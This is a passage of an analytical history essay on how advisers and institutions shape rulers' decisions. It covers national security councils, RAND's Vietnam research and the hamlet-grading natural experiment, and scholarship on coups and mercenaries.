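The army, the navy and the chancellor each had separate access to the Kaiser, and no permanent body made them test one another's claims in front of him. Many countries have since set up national security councils to do this. The United States created its council in 1947 to bring diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officials together with the president.

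Tyler Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) examines why some governments start crises that turn out badly for them. Jost's explanation is based on how information reaches the leader, and he distinguishes four types of institution. In integrated institutions, officials from different departments deliberate with the leader and can check each other's advice. In siloed institutions, each department reports upwards but doesn't share what it knows with the others. Fragmented institutions shut officials out of the leader's decisions, so they have little reason to gather information. The fourth type, dictatorial, is rare.

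Jost classified the institutions of 152 countries between 1946 and 2015. In *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, a review of Jost's book, Mastro (2025) reports that leaders with integrated institutions achieved their aims in international crises more often than other leaders. The type of institution was a better predictor of performance in a crisis than whether the country was a democracy.

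Mao Zedong's rule allows a comparison under a single leader. In 1962 Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader on Taiwan, was preparing to invade the mainland. Jost explains in ChinaTalk's *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking* that Mao called meetings at which diplomats and generals spoke quite freely. The diplomats suspected that Chiang lacked American support and suggested asking Washington. President Kennedy approved a reply confirming that he did, and Mao, who had used force in earlier disputes over Taiwan, held back.

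By 1969 Mao had purged much of his foreign policy bureaucracy in the Cultural Revolution. That March, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on the border because Mao thought a show of force would make the Soviets back down. They escalated instead, and by autumn were hinting at nuclear war. Jost says officials under such a ruler ask "How can I find out what the boss thinks?" instead of trying to find out what is true.

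The pair fits Jost's theory well, but other things had changed too. In 1962 China was weak after a famine, which gave Mao a reason to be careful whatever his diplomats said. He could also ask the United States to restrain Chiang, whereas nobody could restrain the Soviet Union for him. Mastro also objects that the book sometimes treats information as clearer than it is, since officials can be badly informed and leaders can misread accurate reports. She is right, but the statistical pattern can hold even if officials are sometimes wrong, as long as leaders do better on average when officials can correct one another.

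Leaders often choose the worse arrangements deliberately. Officials who know a great deal and meet regularly can more easily embarrass a leader, leak against him or organise a coup. The trade-off between loyalty and competence thus applies to a whole bureaucracy as it did to the vizier. A leader who fears both his officials and a dangerous foreign enemy will tend to keep the officials in silos, because he still needs some of what they know. If his main worries are at home, he may exclude them from decisions altogether.

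Democratic leaders do this too. President Eisenhower used the full National Security Council, while Lyndon Johnson, who feared dissent from his officials, made many of his decisions about Vietnam at small Tuesday lunches. Councils also have limited time. Snyder (2025) studied the American council's agendas from 1947 to 1993 and found that crises crowded out other strategic questions.

### Hawks and doves in the room

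The political scientists Tyler Jost, Joshua Kertzer, Eric Min and Robert Schub argue that advisers' own beliefs shape how they interpret events and which policies they promote. If advisers only told a president what he wanted to hear, it would matter little who attended presidents' meetings. The four tested their argument on the records of 2,685 meetings between presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988.

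The researchers first estimated how hawkish each of the 1,134 speakers was without using what he said in the meetings. They used Cold War surveys that asked members of the American foreign policy elite about their careers and their views on force. With a statistical model, they identified which backgrounds went with hawkish answers, then scored each speaker based on his own background. Research assistants separately recorded 950 decisions about adversaries, of which 702 were hostile and 248 cooperative.

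Advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 per cent more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than those at the 20th. The expected number of hostile decisions was more than three times as high with the most hawkish group of advisers as with the most dovish, when each adviser was weighted by how much he spoke. Those groups were the extremes, so ordinary meetings differed less. The president's own hawkishness had no consistent effect, but the sample included only eight presidents.

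A president who has already decided to use force may invite the advisers who will agree. The researchers tried to allow for this by comparing meetings under the same president and on similar topics. They also found a similar pattern when they ignored attendance and looked only at the council's most senior members month by month. The advisers were not chosen at random, so some doubt remains, but it is hard to explain the whole result by presidents picking advisers who agreed with them, because hawkishness varied far more among the advisers of one president than between administrations.

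This is some of the best evidence that advisers influence rulers. It doesn't show that they improve a ruler's decisions, since a hostile decision may be wise or foolish. The researchers also expect the effect to be weaker under dictators who punish disagreement.

### What Moltke's staff could not decide

An organisation can give a ruler several things that even a brilliant adviser can't. It remembers its mistakes, works on many problems at once, and has people at every headquarters who understand the plan. It can also carry on after its leader leaves, as the Prussian staff did when Moltke retired in 1888 at 87. The Allies thought the staff so dangerous that in 1919 they made Germany close its War Academy.

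But the staff could not tell Prussia's leaders what to aim for in a war. After Königgrätz, King William and several of his generals hoped to march on Vienna and take Austrian land. Bismarck, the prime minister, argued for a quick and generous peace because Prussia might need Austria's goodwill later. He got his way after days of dispute, and Austria stayed neutral when Prussia fought France four years later. Helfferich thought that Germany in 1917 had no statesman with Bismarck's authority over the generals. He had the better argument about the submarines, but he was in Berlin while the Kaiser and his commanders made the decision at Pless.

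## RAND and the war in Vietnam: the limits of analytical advice

Holtzendorff got his numbers from a banker and two grain merchants. After 1945 the United States hired professionals for this kind of work. These economists, mathematicians and political scientists studied war for the government and became known as defence intellectuals. Many worked at the RAND Corporation in California, which began in 1946 as an air force research project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company.

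### Where to put the bombers

In 1951 the Air Staff in Washington asked RAND about basing the bombers that would attack the Soviet Union in a nuclear war. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician by training, led the work. In *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) estimated that bombers based overseas might fly more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as the same bombers could from the United States. But Soviet aircraft could also reach the overseas bases more easily and destroy the bombers on the ground. On these figures alone, a surprise attack that destroyed three-fifths of an overseas force would eliminate its advantage, because the remaining two-fifths could fly only about as many strikes as the whole force could from the United States.

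The full study, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues 1954), weighed four distances: from a base to its targets, to the best points for entering enemy airspace, to its own supplies, and to the places from which the enemy could attack it. The team worked out how these distances together affected costs and losses. They recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases mainly for refuelling. According to a later RAND report, General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the air force, had asked for faster work in 1952, and the team briefed its findings widely. The air force broadly adopted the recommendation. Longer-range bombers and better tankers were already pushing it in that direction, so the study may only have hastened the change.

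The problem suited analysis unusually well because everyone agreed on the aim, the air force could carry out the answer by itself, and the range of Soviet aircraft mattered more than the feelings of Soviet leaders. RAND's *A Little Answer and Some Big Questions for the Target Systems Analysis* acknowledged that the analysts could work out which targets the bombers could reach, but had mostly questions about what hitting them would achieve.

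### Bombing as bargaining

The big question in Vietnam was what bombing would achieve. By 1964, communist insurgents in South Vietnam, whom the Americans called the Viet Cong, were beating the US-backed government. President Johnson's officials considered bombing North Vietnam to make it stop helping the insurgents.

Their plan was based on the theory of graduated pressure. Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who had worked at RAND, argued that the power to hurt an enemy is useful mainly while some of it remains in reserve, because a government that has already lost everything has no reason to give in. The attacker should therefore begin with limited strikes, make a demand, pause to let the enemy comply, and strike harder if he refuses. This works only if the enemy believes that compliance will end the bombing and values what he stands to lose more than what he is fighting for.

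The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, proposed bombing 94 targets in North Vietnam within 20 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but Johnson wanted their support more than their advice. In March 1965 he instead began Rolling Thunder, a bombing campaign that grew heavier in stages and lasted until the autumn of 1968.

It is hard to show that Schelling caused this. John McNaughton, the assistant secretary of defence who helped plan the bombing, was a friend of his from Harvard. The journalist Fred Kaplan describes a meeting where McNaughton asked Schelling what the United States should demand. They needed something that North Vietnam could stop doing and that the Americans could see had stopped, but they could not think of anything. Schelling reportedly also warned that if the bombing did not work within three weeks, it never would. The story relies on memories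 from many years later, but if it is accurate, officials took the theory from Schelling and ignored his advice about when to give up.

Starting gradually also has simpler explanations. Johnson feared that an all-out attack would bring China into the war. *Decisions, Indecisions, Visions and Revisions* (Basha i Novosejt, 2019) argues that Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, favoured bombing because he expected it to be quick and cheap and to remain under civilian control. An official could want those things without having read any game theory. Schelling probably gave officials a vocabulary for graduated bombing, but the evidence doesn't show that they would have chosen differently without him.

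The campaign's failure does not settle the argument about the theory either. Clodfelter, in *Air Power and Limited War*, finds that Rolling Thunder did little to help Johnson secure an independent, non-communist South Vietnam. He blames Johnson's restrictions on the bombing, but also the civilians' failure to agree on its purpose and the air commanders' faith in destroying industry. A supporter of the Joint Chiefs could say that the pressure was too gradual, although North Vietnam had little industry to destroy and its leaders wanted to reunify the country badly enough to accept enormous losses.

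### The war games of 1964

The Pentagon had tested the bombing in war games before Johnson ordered it. From 1962 to 1967 its Joint War Games Agency ran a series called SIGMA. The first game of 1964 took place from 6 to 9 April, according to the archive record of the agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* (1964). Three teams, each with about fifteen soldiers, officials and intelligence officers, made two rounds of decisions. Umpires judged the results without fixed rules, much as in Verdy's version of the Prussian war game.

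An article in War on the Rocks reports that the games repeatedly ended with the bombing leading to a long, expensive war that did political damage at home and abroad, even when the scenario, rules and players changed. The Hoover Institution says the games also correctly predicted when the bombing would start and when marines would land at Da Nang. Some of that accuracy may have come from players who already knew the plans. The forecast that the bombing would fail is more impressive, because nobody had planned that.

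McGeorge Bundy, Johnson's national security adviser, General Curtis LeMay of the air force and Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, all took part in the war games. So the warning reached the people who needed it, but there is little evidence that it changed any important decision. A CIA history of the period concludes that policymakers ignored intelligence estimates and war-game results that did not support their plans. By then they believed that only bombing the North could prevent a collapse of morale in the South.

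A separate government study that year concluded, as the games had, that escalation would neither intimidate North Vietnam nor save the southern government. Robert Johnson, a State Department official, said the study was meant to test whether bombing would persuade the North to give up. According to a press report in the CIA's files, *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam*, Walt Rostow, then the State Department's head of planning, read the study, and the president probably did too.

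The games had repeatedly contradicted the predictions behind the case for bombing. Someone in Bundy's position could reasonably have answered that a game records only what its players and umpires think will happen, but the case for bombing also rested on opinion.

### What the prisoners told RAND

Robert Johnson had also proposed finding out why people joined the Viet Cong, and the Pentagon gave RAND the job. Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell led a team that interviewed 145 prisoners, defectors and suspects between July and December 1964. *Viet Cong Motivation and Morale in 1964* (Donnell, Pauker and Zasloff, 1965) presented the results the following March, the month the marines landed.

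*Roundtable on Mai Elliott. RAND in Southeast Asia* (Martini, Brigham and colleagues 2010) discusses a history by one of RAND's wartime interviewers and reconstructs what happened to the report. Zasloff and Donnell described the Viet Cong as disciplined people who thought they were fighting for their country and for land reform, and who already governed much of the countryside. They also found that bombing and shelling were driving peasants to join. They briefed General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, who asked whether the Viet Cong believed in God. His staff thought the findings had to be wrong. In Washington, McNaughton's deputy Harry Rowen remarked to him after the briefing that the United States seemed to have joined the losing side, and remembered McNaughton agreeing.

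The briefing changed nothing, partly because the only option it gave officials was to withdraw. Guy Pauker, who ran much of RAND's work on the region, wanted research that its clients could act on, so he used the interviews to ask what the Viet Cong feared instead. Changing the question in this way was a subtler kind of self-censorship than deleting a finding, and management consultants would later face the same temptation.

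Leon Gouré, a specialist on the Soviet Union, took over the project. After a short visit and a quick look at the interviews, he decided that the Viet Cong feared American air power above all. He claimed that the evidence contained no case of a villager joining the Viet Cong because bombs or shells had hurt civilians. He thought villagers blamed the Viet Cong for attracting the bombs. RAND's budget for Vietnam research rose very quickly from $100,000 to $1 million, and much of the new money came from the air force. Gouré regularly briefed McNamara in person, as well as Congress and the press.

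Gouré's colleagues objected. RAND asked Konrad Kellen, a refugee from Europe who had served in American army intelligence, to review the evidence. In a recording played in Gladwell's *Saigon, 1965*, Kellen recalls quickly deciding that Gouré was "extremely partisan". In September 1966 Kellen wrote to Gouré to ask whether anyone could guarantee that villagers would not join the Viet Cong after being bombed. Gus Shubert, a RAND manager who went to Saigon to investigate, thought Gouré's methods were shabby. Even Westmoreland found Gouré too optimistic. RAND removed him from Vietnam in April 1967, but by then Rostow, Bundy's successor as national security adviser, had used Gouré's findings in cheerful speeches for the president.

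Senior officials heard both readings, but they heard the pessimistic one in a single round of briefings and the optimistic one regularly. The two also contradict each other less than they seem to, because bombing can terrify the guerrillas in a village and still give their neighbours a reason to join them. Which effect a prisoner described could depend on whether he was asked about his fears or his reasons for joining.

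### Hamlet scores and where the bombs fell

Interviews alone could not show which effect was larger. A map could not either, because American planners often bombed places where the Viet Cong were already strong. About fifty years later, *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin 2017) used the records of a Pentagon computer system to separate cause from effect.

McNamara had been president of Ford, and he brought a group of young RAND analysts with him to the Pentagon, where they measured everything they could. From 1967, American advisers graded the security of South Vietnamese hamlets from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). The advisers' impressions did not always match conditions in the hamlets, so a consulting firm designed a new grading system, which began collecting data in July 1969. Advisers answered 169 questions about each hamlet, and a mainframe computer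 calculated the grade.

The computer began by treating the five grades as equally likely, then adjusted the odds after each answer. Suppose one question is whether armed Viet Cong entered the hamlet that month, and the answer is no. With invented probabilities, the calculation would look like this:

| Grade | Points | Chance of a "no" in such a hamlet | Chance of this grade after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
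| A | 5 | 90% | 36% |
| B | 4 | 70% | 28% |
| C | 3 | 50% | 20% |
| D | 2 | 30% | 12% |
| E | 1 | 10% | 4% |

The last column is each chance of a "no" divided by their total, 250. Multiplying each result by its points and adding the products gives a score of 3.8, which rounds to 4, or a B. Three reassuring answers of this kind would give 4.45, still a B, and a fourth would give 4.60, which rounds up to an A.

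The real system did this separately for 19 topics, rounded each score, and then combined them into one overall grade for the planners. Its probabilities came from a survey of officers, who were told they had been "selected to participate in the design of a Bayesian processor". The officers' guesses varied widely, so the designers threw out the extreme ones and averaged the rest.

The rounding created a natural experiment. A hamlet that scored 4.49 on one topic might get a B overall, while an almost identical hamlet that scored 4.50 got an A. Nobody could have arranged this, because the computer never printed or saved the unrounded scores. Dell and Querubin recalculated them from papers at an army base in Washington and from data tapes that survived because of a lawsuit involving IBM. They could then compare hamlets just below a threshold with hamlets just above it, almost as if the security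 ratings of these hamlets had been assigned at random.

The grade was only one of several things the planners considered, but it affected the bombing. On average, bombs or shells landed near a hamlet's inhabited areas in 28 per cent of months. Falling just below a threshold raised that share by 5.4 percentage points in the next quarter. Hamlets just below and just above a threshold had been very similar before the grading. They also showed no difference in 1969, when the computer produced grades but the planners did not receive them. Dell and Querubin found no sign that the grades directly affected where ground troops or aid teams went, so bombing is the most likely cause of what happened next.

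The last step is to turn the effect of a grade into the effect of bombing. From then until the American withdrawal, hamlets just below a threshold came under fire in about 4.4 percentage points more months than those just above. The estimates imply that armed Viet Cong were present in them about 2.5 points more often. Dividing 2.5 by 4.4 gives 0.57 points of extra Viet Cong presence for each extra point of bombing. The average hamlet came under fire in 26 per cent of months, so going from no bombing to the average amount would add about 15 points. Other outcomes, calculated in the same way, look similar:

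| Outcome | Average | Effect of average bombing compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Viet Cong present in the hamlet | 19% | +15 points |
| Village guerrilla squad active | 38% | +27 points |
| Viet Cong political organisation active | 25% | +25 points |
| Viet Cong attack on the hamlet | 16% | +9 points |
| Village government collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
| All posts on the village committee filled | 84% | −21 points |
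| Children have access to primary school | 88% | −16 points |
| Households active in civic organisations | 29% | −13 points |

The result for guerrilla squads is the most telling, because their members came from the village. Bombing was creating new insurgents, or at least making existing ones more active, not just moving them around. Bombed hamlets then got worse grades the next quarter, which made planners more likely to bomb them again.

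The results also count against two theories popular among American academics. Samuel Huntington, a Harvard political scientist, thought heavy bombing would drive peasants into the cities, out of the insurgents' reach. Dell and Querubin found no sign of movement on a scale close to that. Rostow thought a ruthless show of strength would convince peasants that the government would win. But peasants in the bombed hamlets took less part in government organisations and more in those of the Viet Cong.

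The estimates are imprecise, and the true effect on armed Viet Cong presence could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 26 points. They apply only to hamlets where the grade determined whether they were bombed, not to those planners would have bombed anyway because they had good intelligence about a target. They also concern South Vietnam in the early 1970s, so they are not a test of Schelling's theory, which was about persuading the government of the North. Advisers might have misreported conditions in bombed hamlets, but opinion surveys and separate military records show a similar pattern.

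A second comparison supports the main finding. The marines commanded the northernmost region of South Vietnam, and the army commanded the region next to it. The marines placed small units in villages and spent more effort on schools and clinics, while the army relied on heavy firepower. Hamlets just inside the marines' region suffered fewer Viet Cong attacks than those just across the boundary, and people in the marines' region were 16 percentage points more likely to say they liked Americans. The two services differed in other ways too, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from the rounding.

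The Pentagon could have checked at the time whether bombing made hamlets safer. It had the answers to all 169 questions and records of the bombing, and a method for comparing cases on either side of a cut-off had been in print since 1960. Its analysts put great effort into measuring how secure each hamlet was, but they don't seem to have used the measurements to check the effect of bombing.

### Did the ideas shape the war?

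Kuklick argues in *Blind Oracles* (2007) that the defence intellectuals mattered much less than they and their critics believed. In his view, politicians mostly used the experts' ideas to justify decisions they had already made for other reasons.

Much of the story fits this. By May 1964 officials had drawn up a list of targets in the North and a draft resolution for Congress, according to The New York Times, which published the Pentagon's secret history of the war in 1971. That was before RAND's first prisoner interview and nearly a year before Rolling Thunder. Zasloff and Gouré also allow a comparison that is rare with advisers. They worked for the same organisation and clients on the same project, and the one whose findings suited the policy got the money and the audience. The historian Marilyn Young, writing in the roundtable by Martini and colleagues, concludes that RAND's reports affected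 policymakers only by reinforcing "policies already decided upon".

Dell and Querubin take the opposite view, that social scientists did a great deal to persuade Johnson that American firepower could win the war. They single out Bundy, a political scientist and former Harvard dean, and Rostow, an economist from MIT. Both men advised the president in person, which RAND's analysts rarely did, and the research on Cold War meetings found that hawkish advisers were associated with more hostile decisions.

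But Bundy is an awkward example. He told Johnson that bombing would raise the penalty for guerrilla warfare everywhere, which sounds like Schelling. He then added that "even if it fails, the policy will be worth it", because nobody could accuse the administration of not having done all it could. He would have recommended bombing even if the theory behind it were wrong, so he was not relying much on the theory.

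Kuklick seems mostly right about the decision to fight, but he is less convincing about how the Americans fought. A theory of bargaining may have helped persuade Johnson to prefer gradual bombing to the Joint Chiefs' plan to strike 94 targets. The hamlet grades are a clearer case of analysis affecting the war, because the effect of rounding the scores shows that the grades changed where bombs fell. No politician had already decided to bomb a hamlet because it scored 4.49 rather than 4.50, so the grades cannot merely have justified an earlier choice.

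McNamara's case shows that evidence could change a senior official's mind without necessarily changing the president's. The chronology in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a* records that in November 1965 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency sent him an appraisal of the bombing that contained little good news. Later that month McNamara recommended a pause. By 1966 he was encouraging Johnson to look for a way out of the war. He kept his doubts private, lost influence within the administration, and left office in early 1968.

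One defence of RAND is that nobody should expect a single report to decide a policy. Koehler (1975), in the RAND paper *The Study, Analysis, and Advice Industry*, describes government decisions as a continuing argument in which analysts supply some of the material that each side uses against the other. He thinks people should worry less about any one study than about how open the argument is. By that standard the Vietnam research did badly, because most of it was secret, and Congress and the press heard from Gouré but not from Kellen.

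In 1966 David Mozingo, another RAND researcher, wrote a paper suggesting that North Vietnam could launch a large offensive in the South. His colleagues kept sending it back for further review, and he came to believe they did not want it released. RAND released it after the Tet Offensive of early 1968 had proved him right. He thought it did so in order to claim that it had known all along.

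## Coup handbooks and professional coup planners

While RAND's analysts advised a government already in power, a smaller number of writers and soldiers for hire have claimed to know how to seize power. Most coups succeed or fail within days, which should make them a good test of such claims, but plotters rarely leave honest records. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), the political scientist Naunihal Singh recalls coup-makers who told him, very convincingly, that they had acted because an elected leader was becoming less democratic, but he then found out that they had been considering a coup for years.

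### The state as a machine

Curzio Malaparte, an Italian journalist and early Fascist, argued in *Technique of the Coup d'État* (1931) that seizing power is a technical skill that works almost anywhere. In his account, the Bolsheviks won in October 1917 because of Trotsky's technique, not Lenin's politics. Lenin worried about whether Russia was ready for revolution, while Trotsky needed only a small trained force to take over the services a modern government depends on. Malaparte thought Trotsky could have done the same in a stable country.

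In a speech in Copenhagen the following year, Trotsky himself rejected the theory that technique is enough to seize power. The Bolsheviks had already won over most of the Petrograd garrison before the rising began, so the government had hardly any soldiers left to defend it. Trotsky's later career also counts against the theory. If technique were enough, he should have beaten Stalin in the 1920s, but Stalin controlled party appointments and Trotsky went into exile.

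*Coup d'État* (Luttwak, 2016), the revised edition of a handbook first published in 1968, explains why a few people can overthrow a government. A modern state has permanent officials, soldiers and police who are separate from the politicians in charge. They work in hierarchies and normally carry out an order if it comes from the right source. Plotters who control a small but critical part of the state can therefore use it to remove the government, and most of the rest of the state will carry on as before.

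Unlike Malaparte, Luttwak thinks this works only in some countries. His first condition is that few people take part in politics. Where most people are poor and cut off from the government, they will see a coup as one group of distant rulers replacing another. He thinks plotters in a country like Britain might seize the government but could not keep it for long, because officials and the public would want a legitimate one back. Even a rich country can become vulnerable after a long economic crisis, a lost war or years of unstable coalitions. Luttwak's example is France in 1958, when the army in Algeria was close to revolt and Charles de Gaulle returned to power on his own terms.

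For a coup to succeed, the power also has to be inside the country. The Hungarian revolutionaries of 1956 took control of their own army, police and radio, but the old government had depended on Soviet troops, who took orders from Moscow. The generals who overthrew Ngo Dinh Diem in South Vietnam in 1963 first made sure that the Americans would not warn him.

Luttwak is fairly convincing about where coups happen. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, 22 of 29 coups and attempts since 2010 took place in countries in the bottom tier of the United Nations' development ranking. He is less convincing about why coups succeed, because his claim that only special circumstances will stop a well-planned coup in a poor country is almost impossible to disprove. After any failure, anyone can say that the plan was bad.

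### Did plotters use Luttwak's book?

The best-known story about the book comes from Morocco. In August 1972, air force jets fired on King Hassan II's airliner, but it landed safely. General Mohamed Oufkir, the defence minister and supposed organiser, died the same day. Luttwak writes in his preface that searchers found a blood-spattered, heavily annotated copy of the French edition on the desk in Oufkir's study.

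Luttwak tells the story differently in Statecraft's interview *How to Stage a Coup*, where the king walks into Oufkir's office and shoots him, and Oufkir bleeds to death over a copy of Luttwak's book. The book's preface hints that Oufkir was motivated by ambition, but in the interview he is a loyal servant of the dynasty who wants a more serious king. Hoffman, in *Intelligence Note RAAN-36*, a State Department analysis from the time, called the death a suicide. Luttwak never got the copy because the official who had promised it to him also died.

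Oufkir may well have owned the book, which was a bestseller of its kind. But shooting at an airliner has little to do with Luttwak's theory of turning the state's machinery against the government, so we can learn almost nothing about the advice from the failure. Luttwak also writes that people have documented the book's use in two successive coups in the Philippines, but he doesn't say which. If he means the attempts against President Corazon Aquino in the late 1980s, those failed too.

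Coups continued after Luttwak's book came out in 1968. There were around a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s, according to the Institute for Advanced Study, and about half of them succeeded. This contradicts Luttwak's other claim, which he himself calls megalomaniac, that coups stopped about two years after publication because governments had read the book and protected themselves. Some rulers may have learned from him, but they could have thought without his help of precautions such as putting a nephew in charge of the palace guard.

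### Coups as coordination games

In *Seizing Power* (2014), Singh asks why some coup attempts succeed and others fail. Orbach (2017) explains in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that Singh contrasts his theory with two older ones. Luttwak treats a coup rather like a battle, which the more competent side should win. Others treat it like an election among officers, who back the side they agree with. Singh thinks it is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what he expects the others to do. Officers dread a civil war and the punishment for choosing the losing side, so they try to guess which side their colleagues will join.

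Suppose two battalion commanders hear that a coup has begun, and neither can reach the other. Both slightly prefer the government. If both stay loyal, the government survives and each gets 6 points. If both join the coup, it succeeds and each gets 4. If they split, their men fight each other and each gets nothing. What a commander should do depends on how likely he thinks the other is to join:

| Chance that the other joins | Expected points for joining | Expected points for staying loyal | Best choice |
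|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 4.8 | Stay loyal |
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.0 | Stay loyal |
| 60% | 2.4 | 2.4 | Either |
| 70% | 2.8 | 1.8 | Join |

If both commanders put the coup's chances above 60 per cent, both join, even though neither wanted it. Each knows the other is making the same calculation, so anything they both hear can change both their minds at once. With the same battalions holding the same opinion of the government, each commander may put the chances at 20 per cent and stay in barracks if an unknown captain announces the coup. If the head of the army announces it, each may put them at 70 per cent and join.

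Singh's evidence includes long interviews with officers who had been on both sides of coups in Ghana. Most told him their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. He also studied the Soviet coup of August 1991, in which the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin. Yeltsin's supporters persuaded people that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters were no longer sure their troops would obey, so they called off the attack on parliament.

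Orbach, a historian of failed coups in Germany and Japan, objects that beliefs about what others will do depend on ideology. In July 1944 both sides assumed that German soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler was alive, so the plot collapsed once officers knew he had survived. In Tokyo in February 1936, some undecided officers leaned towards the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. The example above can account for ideology through its payoffs. If a successful coup were worth only 1 point to the commanders instead of 4, each would have to be about 86 per cent sure that the other would join before joining himself.

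The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* makes a more damaging point about the Ghanaian attempt of 1967. Singh thinks the rebels came close because they controlled what people heard, but by his own account they failed when loyal officers arrested them. In Turkey in 2016, rebels took over television stations and still lost. Controlling what people hear can't make them expect a coup to succeed if they have good reasons to doubt it.

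### Generals and captains

If expectations decide coups, senior officers should have a great advantage, and they do. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz 2021) classified 477 attempts between 1950 and 2017 by who led them. "Elite officers" were already part of the political leadership, as defence ministers, service chiefs or members of a junta. "Combat officers" were outsiders to politics, mostly of middle or low rank. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4 per cent of their attempts (roughly 146 of 191) and combat officers in 29 per cent (roughly 83 of 286).

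Singh sorted coups by rank alone and also found that the chance of success rises with rank. But access seems to matter too. Albrecht and colleagues count Gamal Abdel Nasser as a combat officer when he overthrew Egypt's king in 1952, and as an elite officer when he pushed General Naguib aside in 1954. He was a colonel both times, but by 1954 he sat on the ruling council.

Differences in planning can't easily explain a gap of 47 percentage points. Junior officers need a careful plan more than generals do, because they can't simply give the army orders, and nothing suggests that they are worse at planning.

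However, part of the gap may come from when people choose to act. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that plotters move as soon as their chances justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate reflects the odds they are willing to accept. A general with a comfortable life has a lot to lose and may wait until success is nearly certain, while an angry captain may gamble. If so, some of the generals' success comes from patience. But a general can wait partly because his position will sometimes give him good odds.

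In most datasets, about half of coup attempts succeeded. Powell and Thyne introduced the best known dataset in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) and have kept it up to date. It lists 475 attempts from 1950 to 2017, 235 of them successful, and a later version lists 491, about half of them successful. In August 2026 Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger and announced that substantial revisions would follow.

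A success rate of one half overstates plotters' chances because it leaves out plots that never reached an attempt. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* counts 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. The success rate is 54 per cent without the conspiracies and 41 per cent with them. Counting undiscovered conspiracies would lower it further. The standard for success is also low. Powell and Thyne require the plotters to hold power for seven days, and Albrecht and colleagues ten. Luttwak says in his first preface that his techniques concern only taking control of the state, and he has no advice on what to do with it afterwards.

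### Soldiers for hire

Mercenaries are the closest thing to professional coup planners. Powell and Thyne exclude coups by people from outside the state, so mercenaries have no comparable success rate, but their individual careers offer some evidence.

Bob Denard, a French mercenary, took part in four coups or attempted coups in twenty years. In 1975 he helped Ali Soilih secure control of the Comoros, islands off East Africa. In January 1977 he flew into Benin with about ninety men and retreated within hours. In 1978 he landed in the Comoros with about fifty men, overthrew Soilih and restored the president Soilih had replaced. He then ran the presidential guard for eleven years, largely with South African money, until the president was shot dead in 1989 and French troops arrived. When he seized the islands again in 1995, France sent soldiers and he surrendered in about a week.

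Denard succeeded where the local army was tiny and France did not object. At his trial in Paris, a former head of French foreign intelligence testified that the secret services used men like Denard for operations they could not carry out themselves. Denard presumably knew as much about staging coups in 1995 as he had in 1978, but in 1995 France wanted him out.

Simon Mann was even better qualified. He was a former officer in Britain's special forces and had helped run private military companies in Africa. In March 2004, police in Zimbabwe arrested him and dozens of other men on their way to overthrow the president of Equatorial Guinea, Teodoro Obiang. South African intelligence and several other people had known about the plot. Mann spent more than five years in prison.

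Jordan Goudreau, a former American special forces soldier, negotiated with representatives of the Venezuelan opposition in 2019 about removing Nicolás Maduro. They broke with him, but a force of about sixty men went ahead with the plan in May 2020. The Associated Press had published an account of it two days earlier, and Maduro's government already had informants inside the group. Venezuelan forces killed several of the men and captured most of the rest. Maduro stayed in power until January 2026.

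Both plots failed before a clever plan could have helped. Better planners might have kept the plots secret, but they would still have found no important officer in the country ready to join them. Foreign training of local officers does not seem decisive either. In *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh looks at nine coups and attempts within twelve months and concludes that Western training of the armies involved did not drive them.

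### Iran, August 1953

The CIA's reputation for expertise in coups goes back to Iran, where it worked with British intelligence to remove the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, who had nationalised the country's British-owned oil industry. The plan relied on the Shah, who signed a decree dismissing Mosaddegh. On the night of 15 August an officer went to deliver it, but Mosaddegh had been warned and had him arrested. The Shah fled abroad. On 19 August, crowds and army units took over Tehran and made General Fazlollah Zahedi prime minister.

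Kermit Roosevelt, who ran the operation in Tehran, presents himself in his memoir *Countercoup* (1979) as a man who kept his nerve. He reports that the Shah told him he owed his throne to God, his people, his army and Roosevelt. The CIA's internal history, which Donald Wilber wrote in 1954 and The New York Times published in 2000, is less flattering. Headquarters had already decided that the operation had failed and told the station to give up. Wilber credits the station with spreading news of the decree, but he had helped write the plan and had reason to defend it.

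Historians still disagree about who was mainly responsible for what happened on 19 August. Mark Gasiorowski thinks the coup would not have happened without the Americans and the British. Darioush Bayandor, a former Iranian diplomat, argues in *Iran and the CIA* (2010) that it was mostly carried out by senior clerics and Iranian officers for reasons of their own. In both accounts, the coup as planned failed on the first night. The decree, which only the Shah could have signed, was probably the CIA's most useful contribution, because it gave officers a lawful reason to change sides and grounds to expect that others would too.

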